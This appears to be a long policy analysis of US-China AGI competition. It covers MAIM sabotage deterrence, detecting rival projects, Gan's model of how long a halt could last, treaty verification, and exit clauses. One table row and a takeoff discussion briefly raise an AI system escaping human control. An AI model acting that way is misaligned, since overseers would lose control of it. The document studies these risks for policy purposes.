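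The scenario is a useful test of how American officials might reason under pressure. Since nobody played China, it can't show whether Beijing would attack after learning of the American company's breakthrough. And because that company may already have AGI, the Americans have less reason for a desperate strike than a government that is clearly losing.

Schelling, who helped to run war games for American officials in the Cold War, valued the games partly because people can't list the things that would never occur to them. A game can reveal an option or a misunderstanding that its designers hadn't considered. It is much worse at measuring how often something would happen. If six runs of an exercise all ended without an attack, the true chance of an attack could still be as high as about 39% (at the usual 95% confidence level), even if each run were a perfect copy of reality. After 43 peaceful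 runs, it could still be as high as about 7%.

No game perfectly reproduces a real crisis, and its errors can make a first strike look more or less likely than it is. Players risk nothing real, which may make them reckless. But they may also behave more responsibly than real governments, because they face no voters, generals or rivals for office.

### What leaders believe about AGI

Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief in the danger of superintelligence may be preventing a first strike. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and without evidence or experience of it, officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that doubts the danger has no reason to bomb a rival over it, but it will also underestimate the risk of losing control of its own AI.

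Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma in the RAND findings. Experts could explain to policymakers how powerful AI might become, or say little and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Most people would choose the first, he writes, but a leader who is "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI will transform the world) is more likely to attack. People who want a halt face the same problem, since they can't get one without persuading governments that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful.

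Keeping leaders ignorant of the danger doesn't look like a good solution. AI companies advertise their progress, and a government that discovered the danger late would have less time to negotiate and might be more likely to panic. But leaders' incentives could depend heavily on whether they think superintelligence can be controlled. If they expect it to obey its owner and give that owner lasting dominance, they have a motive to race and to attack rivals. If they instead think nobody could control it, they may still want to stop a rival's project, but they have no reason to protect a monopoly of their own.

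The RAND exercises give some support to this distinction. Participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work, while those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds, using game theory, that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

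Chinese leaders may take the prospect of superintelligence less seriously than American ones. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy but is not, and may never be, as central a goal as it is in Silicon Valley. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and to have capable spies and analysts. He also notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in America doubt that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China might recognise the danger only when an American project was nearly finished, and would then have few peaceful ways to respond.

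An article in Lawfare calls it debatable whether Xi Jinping and other top Chinese leaders think AGI is imminent, but suggests that faster progress in American laboratories, continued controls on chip exports and more aggressive rhetoric could force them to reconsider. If they then decided that China's approach was inadequate, they might look for ways to slow American development, as the United States has tried to slow China's. American officials therefore influence Chinese beliefs whether or not they mean to, including when they tell domestic audiences that the winner of the race will dominate everyone else.

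### The comparison with Cuba

Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that either country would attack, including the possibility that cyberattacks wouldn't work. But they still take the danger seriously because of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in 1962, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

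The missiles in Cuba would not have given the Soviet Union anything close to that. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy's advisers that the missiles barely changed the military balance. Kennedy still accepted a serious risk of war to remove them. If a government will run that risk over a modest shift in power, it might accept a greater risk over superintelligence.

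During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of the air strike that some of his advisers wanted. This gave Khrushchev time to back down. He withdrew the missiles in exchange for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is evidence that leaders will make dangerous threats, but weaker evidence that they will attack first.

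Kennedy also had photographs of the missile sites, and his analysts could estimate when the missiles would be ready. Photographs of a data centre reveal much less. This uncertainty might make a government hesitate. It might also lead the two sides to very different estimates of who was ahead, and Rendall and colleagues warn that both could enter a war expecting to win. One side might not know that its rival had already hacked its systems.

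The United States was also the stronger side in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In that case a leading state took risks to preserve its position, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding better than it fits the fear that a trailing state will attack in desperation.

### Taiwan

An attack on AI development could begin outside both superpowers' territory. China claims Taiwan, the main source of advanced AI chips, as its own, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. A blockade or invasion would also interrupt the supply of chips to the United States.

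A war over Taiwan could greatly disrupt AI development. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. An interruption in TSMC's supply would hurt every country that relied on its chips, but a government that expected to lose the AI race might accept that harm.

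A war over Taiwan would be a slow way to stop one particular project. Chips already installed in American data centres would keep working, and a developer only months from superintelligence might not need new ones. China would have to act well before the project was finished, when its leaders would have the most reason to doubt that superintelligence was coming. The United States might also enter the war, so attacking Taiwan would not necessarily be safer for China than striking American soil.

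AI is therefore more likely to be one motive among several. Chinese leaders who already wanted to take Taiwan might act sooner if they expected American AI to make an invasion impossible in a few years. American leaders might be more determined to defend the island because their AI industry depends on it.

A war over Taiwan that started for reasons unrelated to AI could also lead to attacks on AI projects. In peacetime, a government that bombs another country's data centre risks starting a war. Once the two countries are already fighting, that risk no longer deters an attack, and the main remaining restraint is the fear that the war will become nuclear.

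## Could a rival detect and disable a project in time?

A government willing to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project would have to recognise the danger early enough and then stop the project. MAIM works only if states can do both fairly reliably. Even without that ability, a government could launch a preventive attack if it believed the attack would succeed.

### What outsiders can see

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that uses satellite images and permits to track their construction and power supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment in operation. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

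If a non-profit institute can measure frontier data centres from public sources, an intelligence service can presumably do better. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that these centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground.

But these methods measure how much computing a site can do, not what the computing is used for. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its "compute" figures estimate what the AI chips at a site could do. A satellite image looks much the same whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI system.

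Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, adds that chips, computing power and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much, and none of them is visible in overhead imagery. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A secret government project would presumably give even less warning than R1, which DeepSeek published.

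Under MAIM, the most important activity to detect is AI systems doing AI research on their own, which may also be the hardest to see. Companies can use a new system internally long before they release it, and outsiders know about automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI largely because the companies chose to publish figures. Automated research might not need an unusual building either. If each of the 10,000 automated researchers that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined needed 10 kilowatts of computing equipment (an invented figure), together they would use 100 MW, about a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity, not counting the power for their experiments.

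Spies could fill some of the gaps, though probably not equally well for both sides. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax and open societies limit what their own counterintelligence services can do. The United States can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but he expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate. If he is right, the United States would be more likely to misjudge a Chinese project than China would be to misjudge an American one.

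A state with enough access to see how far a rival has got may also be able to steal its methods. A defender of MAIM, commenting under an article by two of its critics, partly welcomed this, writing that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The victim might see it differently, and Arnold expects both states to respond with heavy secrecy and possibly with false information that understates their progress.

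### Deciding when a project has gone too far

Even with good intelligence, a government wouldn't know when to act, because the leading state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, as Abecassis and Delaney both note. By Anthropic's own ratings, for example, AI took on a fast-growing share of the company's research during 2026, but it is hard to identify a month in which that growth would have justified an attack by a rival.

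A government that acts too early may start a war over a project that does not exist. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service.

Such mistakes could be common even if the intelligence is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state watches 1,000 projects and 50 of them are real bids for superintelligence. Its analysts correctly flag 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if the state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit ordinary projects. A stricter standard of proof would prevent many of these attacks, but the analysts would miss more of the real bids.

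A state that expects to lose its independence if it fails to detect a rival's bid for superintelligence will lean towards acting on weak evidence, and its rival knows this. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects an attack as soon as it looks close to success, and so considers attacking first.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), within weeks of MAIM's publication. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's progress so intensely that misperception would become very likely.

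MAIM's defenders reply that doubt about how a rival would respond can deter. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws work well enough with undefined words such as "reasonable". Delaney argues that although nobody has published exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, Russia would probably intrude more often if it were sure that nobody would respond.

In the NATO example, though, both sides can see the aircraft on radar, so the uncertainty is mostly about the response. With AI, a government may be unsure whether its rival has done anything provocative. A leader who doesn't know how much China will tolerate may well slow down, as MAIM's defenders hope. But China could still misread a project that had already slowed down.

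Delaney also suggests that early, limited sabotage could show the leader which activities a rival won't tolerate. This might work if the leader notices the sabotage, traces it to the right country and understands which activity provoked it, but the leader would learn very little from a training run that failed for no obvious reason.

### Whether sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and consider whether MAIM has each one. They think it lacks four and that the other three are in doubt.

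| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | No development in AI is an equally clear trigger | Missing |
| The victim can see the attack coming | A state may conceal its project, and rivals may misjudge what it can do | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Missing |
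| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what advanced AI attacks could disable | In doubt |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Developers might rebuild, or move their work elsewhere | In doubt |
| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | An AI system might escape human control | In doubt |
| Both sides understand all this | Governments don't yet follow MAIM's logic | Missing |

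Hendrycks and Khoja object that this holds MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A state practising MAIM acts before the feared capability exists, so it needs neither weapons that survive a first strike nor proof of who attacked. They are right about those two rows. The danger of losing control of AI is one of MAIM's main reasons for stopping a project, so it hardly counts against MAIM's threat. The other four rows still matter, because a state has to be able to see a project, recognise it and stop it, and its rival has to expect this.

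Anonymous sabotage could also lead the victim to blame the wrong country, a risk that the defenders mention less. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. If Russia did so and left no trace, Washington might blame Beijing.

The target of sabotage can also make threats. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American nuclear posture review of 2018 indicated that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals as evidence that vague threats deter. But if such threats deter attacks on the American power grid, they might also deter attacks on American data centres, and China might then decide that sabotage was too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear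 war.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr consider the threat not credible because, in Mazarr's summary, neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

"Hundreds" may be too high for the sites that matter most. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites across North America, Europe and Asia, so any single country had fewer than 75 on the list. The list isn't complete, but only some of its sites could host the largest training runs. The three biggest had about 2,800 MW between them in November. An attacker might need to disable only one or a few sites to interrupt one enormous training run.

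Stopping automated research would be harder. If 10,000 AI researchers need only 100 MW, any of the three biggest sites could run several times that number, and so could many smaller ones. A developer with copies of its model in several places could resume work soon after losing one of them. Dispersal is therefore a fairly weak objection when a project depends on one giant training run, but a much stronger one when the project is automated research, which MAIM is mainly meant to stop.

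### How much delay is enough

Sabotage may be useful even if it just delays a project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only has to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

A developer that lost its only suitable site could lose a lot of time. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports, based on Epoch's data, that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. If the developer could move to another site, it might lose only weeks.

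Sabotage that delays one project can also change which state is ahead. Suppose the United States leads China by four months and sabotage delays it by six. China is then two months ahead, as long as its own work continues. The United States would have strong reason to retaliate, and if that delayed China by six months too, the United States would regain its four-month lead and both projects would have lost six months. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would consider this a success, but a Chinese government that mainly feared American domination would have taken a serious risk and still be behind.

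Delaney thinks China might offer to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown, and that the offer would make the United States more likely to agree. If China attacked American projects while expanding its own, he expects the United States would escalate. The threat of attack is probably most useful when combined with a negotiated limit.

### The time available

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also point out that the threat of attack is temporary. In Mazarr's summary, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack can then prevent the attack. A state that expects this has a reason to hurry, which MAIM is supposed to discourage.

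The speed of AI progress determines how long a rival has to act. Delaney writes that the leader may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is very slow, which gives a rival less reason to attack, while a rival may not notice very fast progress until it is too late. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China a motive and enough time, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect one of about that length. Arnold is less confident and mentions Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within "minutes, hours, or days", which would be too fast for any government to stop through sabotage.

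A rival may also have too little time if superintelligence takes months to arrive. Suppose it needs three months to become confident that automated research has begun and two more to decide what to do. If superintelligence arrives a year after the research begins, the rival has seven months to act. It can try something mild, wait for a reaction and go further only if it has to. If superintelligence arrives after six months, the rival has one month to act and will be tempted to go straight to its most destructive options. If superintelligence arrives after four months, the rival has only one month left once it is confident, and must decide in less than the two months it needs if it is to act in time.

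The escalation ladder that is supposed to make MAIM safer therefore takes time that a fast project wouldn't allow.

### Fewer mild options

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a large project with government support to be much better protected than today's companies. Such a project could also use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could leave rivals able to threaten only missile strikes.

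Milder methods may already be weaker than MAIM assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces, there have been rather few cyberattacks that severely affected a chosen target. They add that the standoff could become unstable if just one important rival ran out of mild options.

Better security would also make a project harder to observe. In one example, a state starts to hide its most advanced work, and its opponent wrongly concludes that the work is in a particular data centre. To keep its threat believable, the opponent considers firing missiles at the building. The attack would risk nuclear war and might not delay the project.

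Under the MAIM proposal, states would leave their data centres unfortified, but they have other reasons to protect their laboratories, such as preventing theft by criminals and terrorists. If the United States makes its AI industry more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, limited sabotage by a rival will be less effective, whether or not the United States is trying to build superintelligence.

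Technical progress may weaken the threat too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotaging data centres can do little to stop improvements in algorithms and chips, or new ways of training a model across many sites. MIRI's treaty drafters estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 1,000 MW today would need about 37 MW in three years. Developers would still want giant data centres to build even better systems, but a state aiming for a fixed level of ability could eventually reach it in an unmonitored building.

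*Against racing to AGI* therefore argues that deterrence would probably slow AI development for a while without halting it, and that escalation is quite plausible in the end unless the rivals become less threatening to each other. But the paper doesn't reject deterrence. A race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and the paper leaves open whether deterrence or a race would raise that risk more.

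### Putting odds on it

Objections to MAIM concern different parts of it, and Delaney separates them by dividing its forecast into three claims. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates the probability of each claim, assuming the previous ones are true.

| Claim | His estimate | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | China may not see the danger coming, or may trust its nuclear weapons to protect it |
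| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | There is no clear threshold, China may fear retaliation, and it may hope to catch up instead |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Work may continue in protected or scattered sites, and Washington may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM's dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his definitions, though, China's attacks cause a six-month delay if the first two rows are true, which has a 42% chance. The 25% is the chance that this happens and the United States then backs down.

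Hidden research and sudden breakthroughs mostly reduce the 70% estimate, since China can't fear a project it doesn't know about. Unclear thresholds, dispersed sites and better security mostly reduce the 60% estimate for effective attacks. Dispersal and security also make the United States less likely to back down, so they lower two of the estimates for MAIM. If both fell to 40%, the total would fall from 25% to about 11%.

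The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney calls the claims only "largely independent". The estimates also leave out some ways for MAIM to succeed. For example, he notes that if American leaders thought China was very likely to attack and that they themselves would then give in, they might decide not to race, or at least not visibly.

His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China seriously damages American AI projects and the United States refuses to back down. There would be two such outcomes for every three in which MAIM works as its designers hope.

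## Would a halt stay in force?

Governments that halted AI development would still have their chips, engineers and existing models, so any of them could start again. Critics of a halt fear that each would be tempted to resume development before the others did.

Thomas Schelling made the same argument about nuclear disarmament in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. He pointed out that governments that scrapped their bombs would still know how to build them, so they could threaten each other with rearmament. Peace between them would depend on how fast each could rearm, how much advantage a small head start gave, and whether one side could destroy the other's factories first.

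He returned to the subject in 2009, when nuclear abolition had again become a respectable goal. In a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he described a disarmed world in which a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons and lists of foreign nuclear facilities to attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, because the first country to rebuild a few bombs could coerce the others.

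Bollfrass (2009), replying to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, wrote that this argument rested on the claims that nobody could verify disarmament and that the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons would make them irresistible in a major crisis. Critics of an AI halt rely on much the same claims.

An AI halt would leave more of the necessary equipment in place than nuclear abolition would. Most proposals would let people go on using existing models, so data centres would keep running, and a government could cheat by giving the machines different work. But the members would keep their nuclear weapons, so a cheat couldn't coerce a nuclear power until its AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The cheat would also have to build something nobody has built before, whereas Schelling's governments would be rebuilding a weapon they had already made. A halt would therefore be fairly calm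 by comparison if it began years away from superintelligence, but much more like Schelling's disarmed world if it began when an intelligence explosion was close.

### A model of the time available

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long such a halt could last between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The model covers progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which would take the leader 18 months at full speed.

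The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap, and at first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must cover the last stretch by itself. In a simplified version with a constant pace of research, catching up takes

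(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

times as long as the original lead, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is about 4, the multiple is about 2, so a six-month lead gives a leader that has stopped about 12 months.

If both countries agree to pause for 36 months and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has 12 months before the follower draws level. Gan calls those 12 months, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, the response window.

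The time available to detect cheating shrinks even if everyone complies at first. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that four times as much computing makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating after a year can therefore do research twice as fast as it could at the beginning, and needs only 8.6 months to catch up. After two years it needs 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to notice cheating would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

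To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond
- 1.0 if both race openly
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other gets ahead

A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in an open race. If the chance of being caught is P, cheating is worth P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2, which falls to 2.5 when P is about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. They make findings at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383, which for a 12-month window means one finding every 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, inspectors have to make findings at twice that rate.

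Monitoring also costs each country money, 27m in the example, where m is the monthly rate of findings. A country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, deterring a cheat requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than it gains from the halt.

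Cooperation lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify it. This makes mutual restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The model stops applying then, without the halt having failed, because a breakout would take longer than the 4.2 months left before everyone restarts anyway.

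| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power and learns nothing from the leader | Never |
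| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 19.1 |

### Which assumptions drive the dates

Gan describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs are illustrative, and two of the main inputs, the values a country puts on survival and on control, are not based on any evidence. When Gan varies inputs one at a time, computing growth and the cost of monitoring change the date most, while a longer takeoff hardly changes it.

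The example also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower's cheating isn't decisive, but the leader's might be. Under Gan's formula for a secret programme that has to run to the end, the window becomes too short at about month 22.8.

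Deterrence here means only that a country would not gain, on average, by cheating. With the cheapest monitoring that meets this standard, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its independence would hardly accept that risk. To reduce it to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about six times as many findings a month, and monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before both countries would pay for it.

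The victim of cheating can respond only by restarting its own programme, and it may not want to. When Gan models a much more dangerous race, with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, but the cost of monitoring ends the agreement at month 10.4. The governments most afraid of AI are therefore the least able to deter cheating by threatening to race. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing sanctions, sabotage and military strikes, which bring back many of the dangers of MAIM.

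A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement's life by eight months, so each country has a good reason to keep a laboratory on standby with its staff, chips and plans in place. To outsiders, this would look like preparation to cheat. Schelling's hair-trigger mobilisation plans would raise the same suspicion, since a country could use a plan for responding to another's breakout to carry out its own.

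### What builds up during a pause

In the example, computing power grows 64-fold over the 36 months. When the leader restarts, it makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18 months before the pause, so the halt has delayed the dangerous transition but made it five times as fast. In Powell's models, shifts in power cause wars when they are sudden, so a halt that let chips accumulate could make its end more dangerous.

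Better algorithms would add to this. Gan assumes that compliant countries stop all research into capabilities, but a limit on training alone wouldn't stop that research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that AI would keep improving under such a limit because of better algorithms and training data. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's treaty drafters estimated, the effective computing power of the largest legal training run would grow 27-fold in three years. With Gan's growth in chips included, a country that left the agreement at that point could command about 1,700 times as much effective computing power as when the halt began.

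That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that governments restrict neither chips nor research. The MIRI draft would restrict both. If the stock of chips stayed constant, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Chip factories are much easier to find than small research teams, so governments could slow the growth in chips more reliably than the progress of algorithms.

### What inspectors would have to see

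Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. Inspectors also learn secrets, and a country may value those more than the money.

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe treat this problem as central to arms control. They consider whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces, which helps to explain why governments let them in. Inspectors of AI might need to see algorithms, training data and how companies and armies use them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead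 zone" for arms control.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests to a superintelligence project and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and that verification has succeeded under these conditions in the past.

The two pairs are partly discussing different things. Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a general technology like electricity, and they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep AI weapons recognisably different from civilian products. Katzke and Futerman are discussing a single enormous project. If superintelligence required one giant training run at a special site, they would probably be right. But if it came from thousands of copies of an existing model doing research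 on servers that also work for banks and hospitals, the project would fail both tests. The growth of automated research in 2026 makes the second case hard to dismiss.

Governments can also make a technology easier to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe describe how long-range missiles and space rockets at first had similar launch sites in the 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles to remote underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. A halt could create such a difference on purpose by requiring members to declare every large cluster of chips. Any undeclared cluster would then be a violation, whatever it was computing. Inspectors would still have to find out what the declared clusters were being used for.

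The National Institute for Public Policy (July 2026) called it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It considers AI a general capability that states compete for by acquiring computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting AI systems but a weaker one to the drafted halts, which count chips, though nobody can cap talent in the same way.

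### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 suggest that good instruments wouldn't settle whether a halt would stay in force. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors who went to check could also spy. The two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

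Daley thinks AI would make this kind of dispute worse, because each attempt to solve one problem aggravates another. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The other side then grows more doubtful and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also lets them infer more from harmless records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Governments would also have to consider what a rival's future AI could learn from data collected today.

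Domestic opponents of a halt can use any remaining doubt about whether violations would be detected to argue against it. In the nuclear test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and the two camps disagreed about how much it mattered. Opponents of an AI halt could similarly argue that a country could hide a training run by splitting it among many small sites.

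He recommends "filterability", meaning that inspectors' tools should separate the answer to a compliance question from all other information, and that the inspected country should be able to check this. He admits that it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Inspectors must also be fast, because if they discover a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model, they are too late to prevent it.

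Daley's test case would require much less of the leading country than a halt. Countries would only have to declare and monitor large training runs, and could go on developing AI. He thinks even this would be unattractive to a leader that expected a lasting monopoly, because warning its rivals would weaken its advantage.

The 1963 treaty also shows how negotiators might reach a weak compromise on AI. It exempted underground tests, which the superpowers continued for decades. An AI treaty could similarly ban giant training runs, which are easy to see, but exempt less visible automated research inside ordinary data centres. That exemption might leave open the path to superintelligence that worries people most.

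These difficulties might be overcome. Baker (2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. According to Gan, the study stresses quick detection and rules that change with the technology. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises designers to avoid worst-case thinking and to do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. Scientists did this early technical work for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but they needed two decades to develop and test methods that the treaty later used, and designers of an AI halt might not have that long.

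A halt on superintelligence would require the United States and China to accept some of the most intrusive inspections that governments have ever allowed. Nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026). The two countries have so far agreed only to talk, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that their September 2026 arrangements have no verification or enforcement.

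### How a halt would end

Governments are more likely to join a halt if they can see a way out of it, but the way out affects how they behave while it lasts. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified what members had to achieve before the treaty could end. Mostly they explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke then graded the accuracy and verifiability of seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether AI has become safe enough to develop, and verifiable if everyone can tell when somebody has met it.

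| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
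| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later agreement on the condition | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition for ending a halt rates highly on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI is safe. A panel of experts might judge safety well, but governments could disagree with its priorities or its level of caution. People could also manipulate some of the conditions. For example, anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an AI incident, and companies eager to restart might meet the literal requirements of a safety test without making their systems safe.

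If a halt has a fixed end date and developers are confident that members won't renew it, they can spend its last years preparing to resume development at full speed. They can order chips, build data centres, hire researchers and plan their first training runs without breaking a limit on training. A government that sees its rival doing this has to prepare as well or expect to be behind when the halt ends. In Gan's model, a country that restarted with four times its rival's computing power would do research twice as fast at the same level of capability.

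A halt could end roughly as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and ran until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and its navy worked on designs for battleships of nearly twice the limit while the treaty was still in force. Japan began building the first of them, the *Yamato*, in November 1937.

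A known end date does discourage cheating late in the pause, because a secret breakout no longer has time to succeed before everyone restarts, as in the last months of Gan's example. But it also encourages countries to stockpile legally, so negotiators would also have to restrict chips and construction to prevent this.

Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could leave with four months' notice, a period based on how quickly an outsider might build a competing data centre. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to leave.

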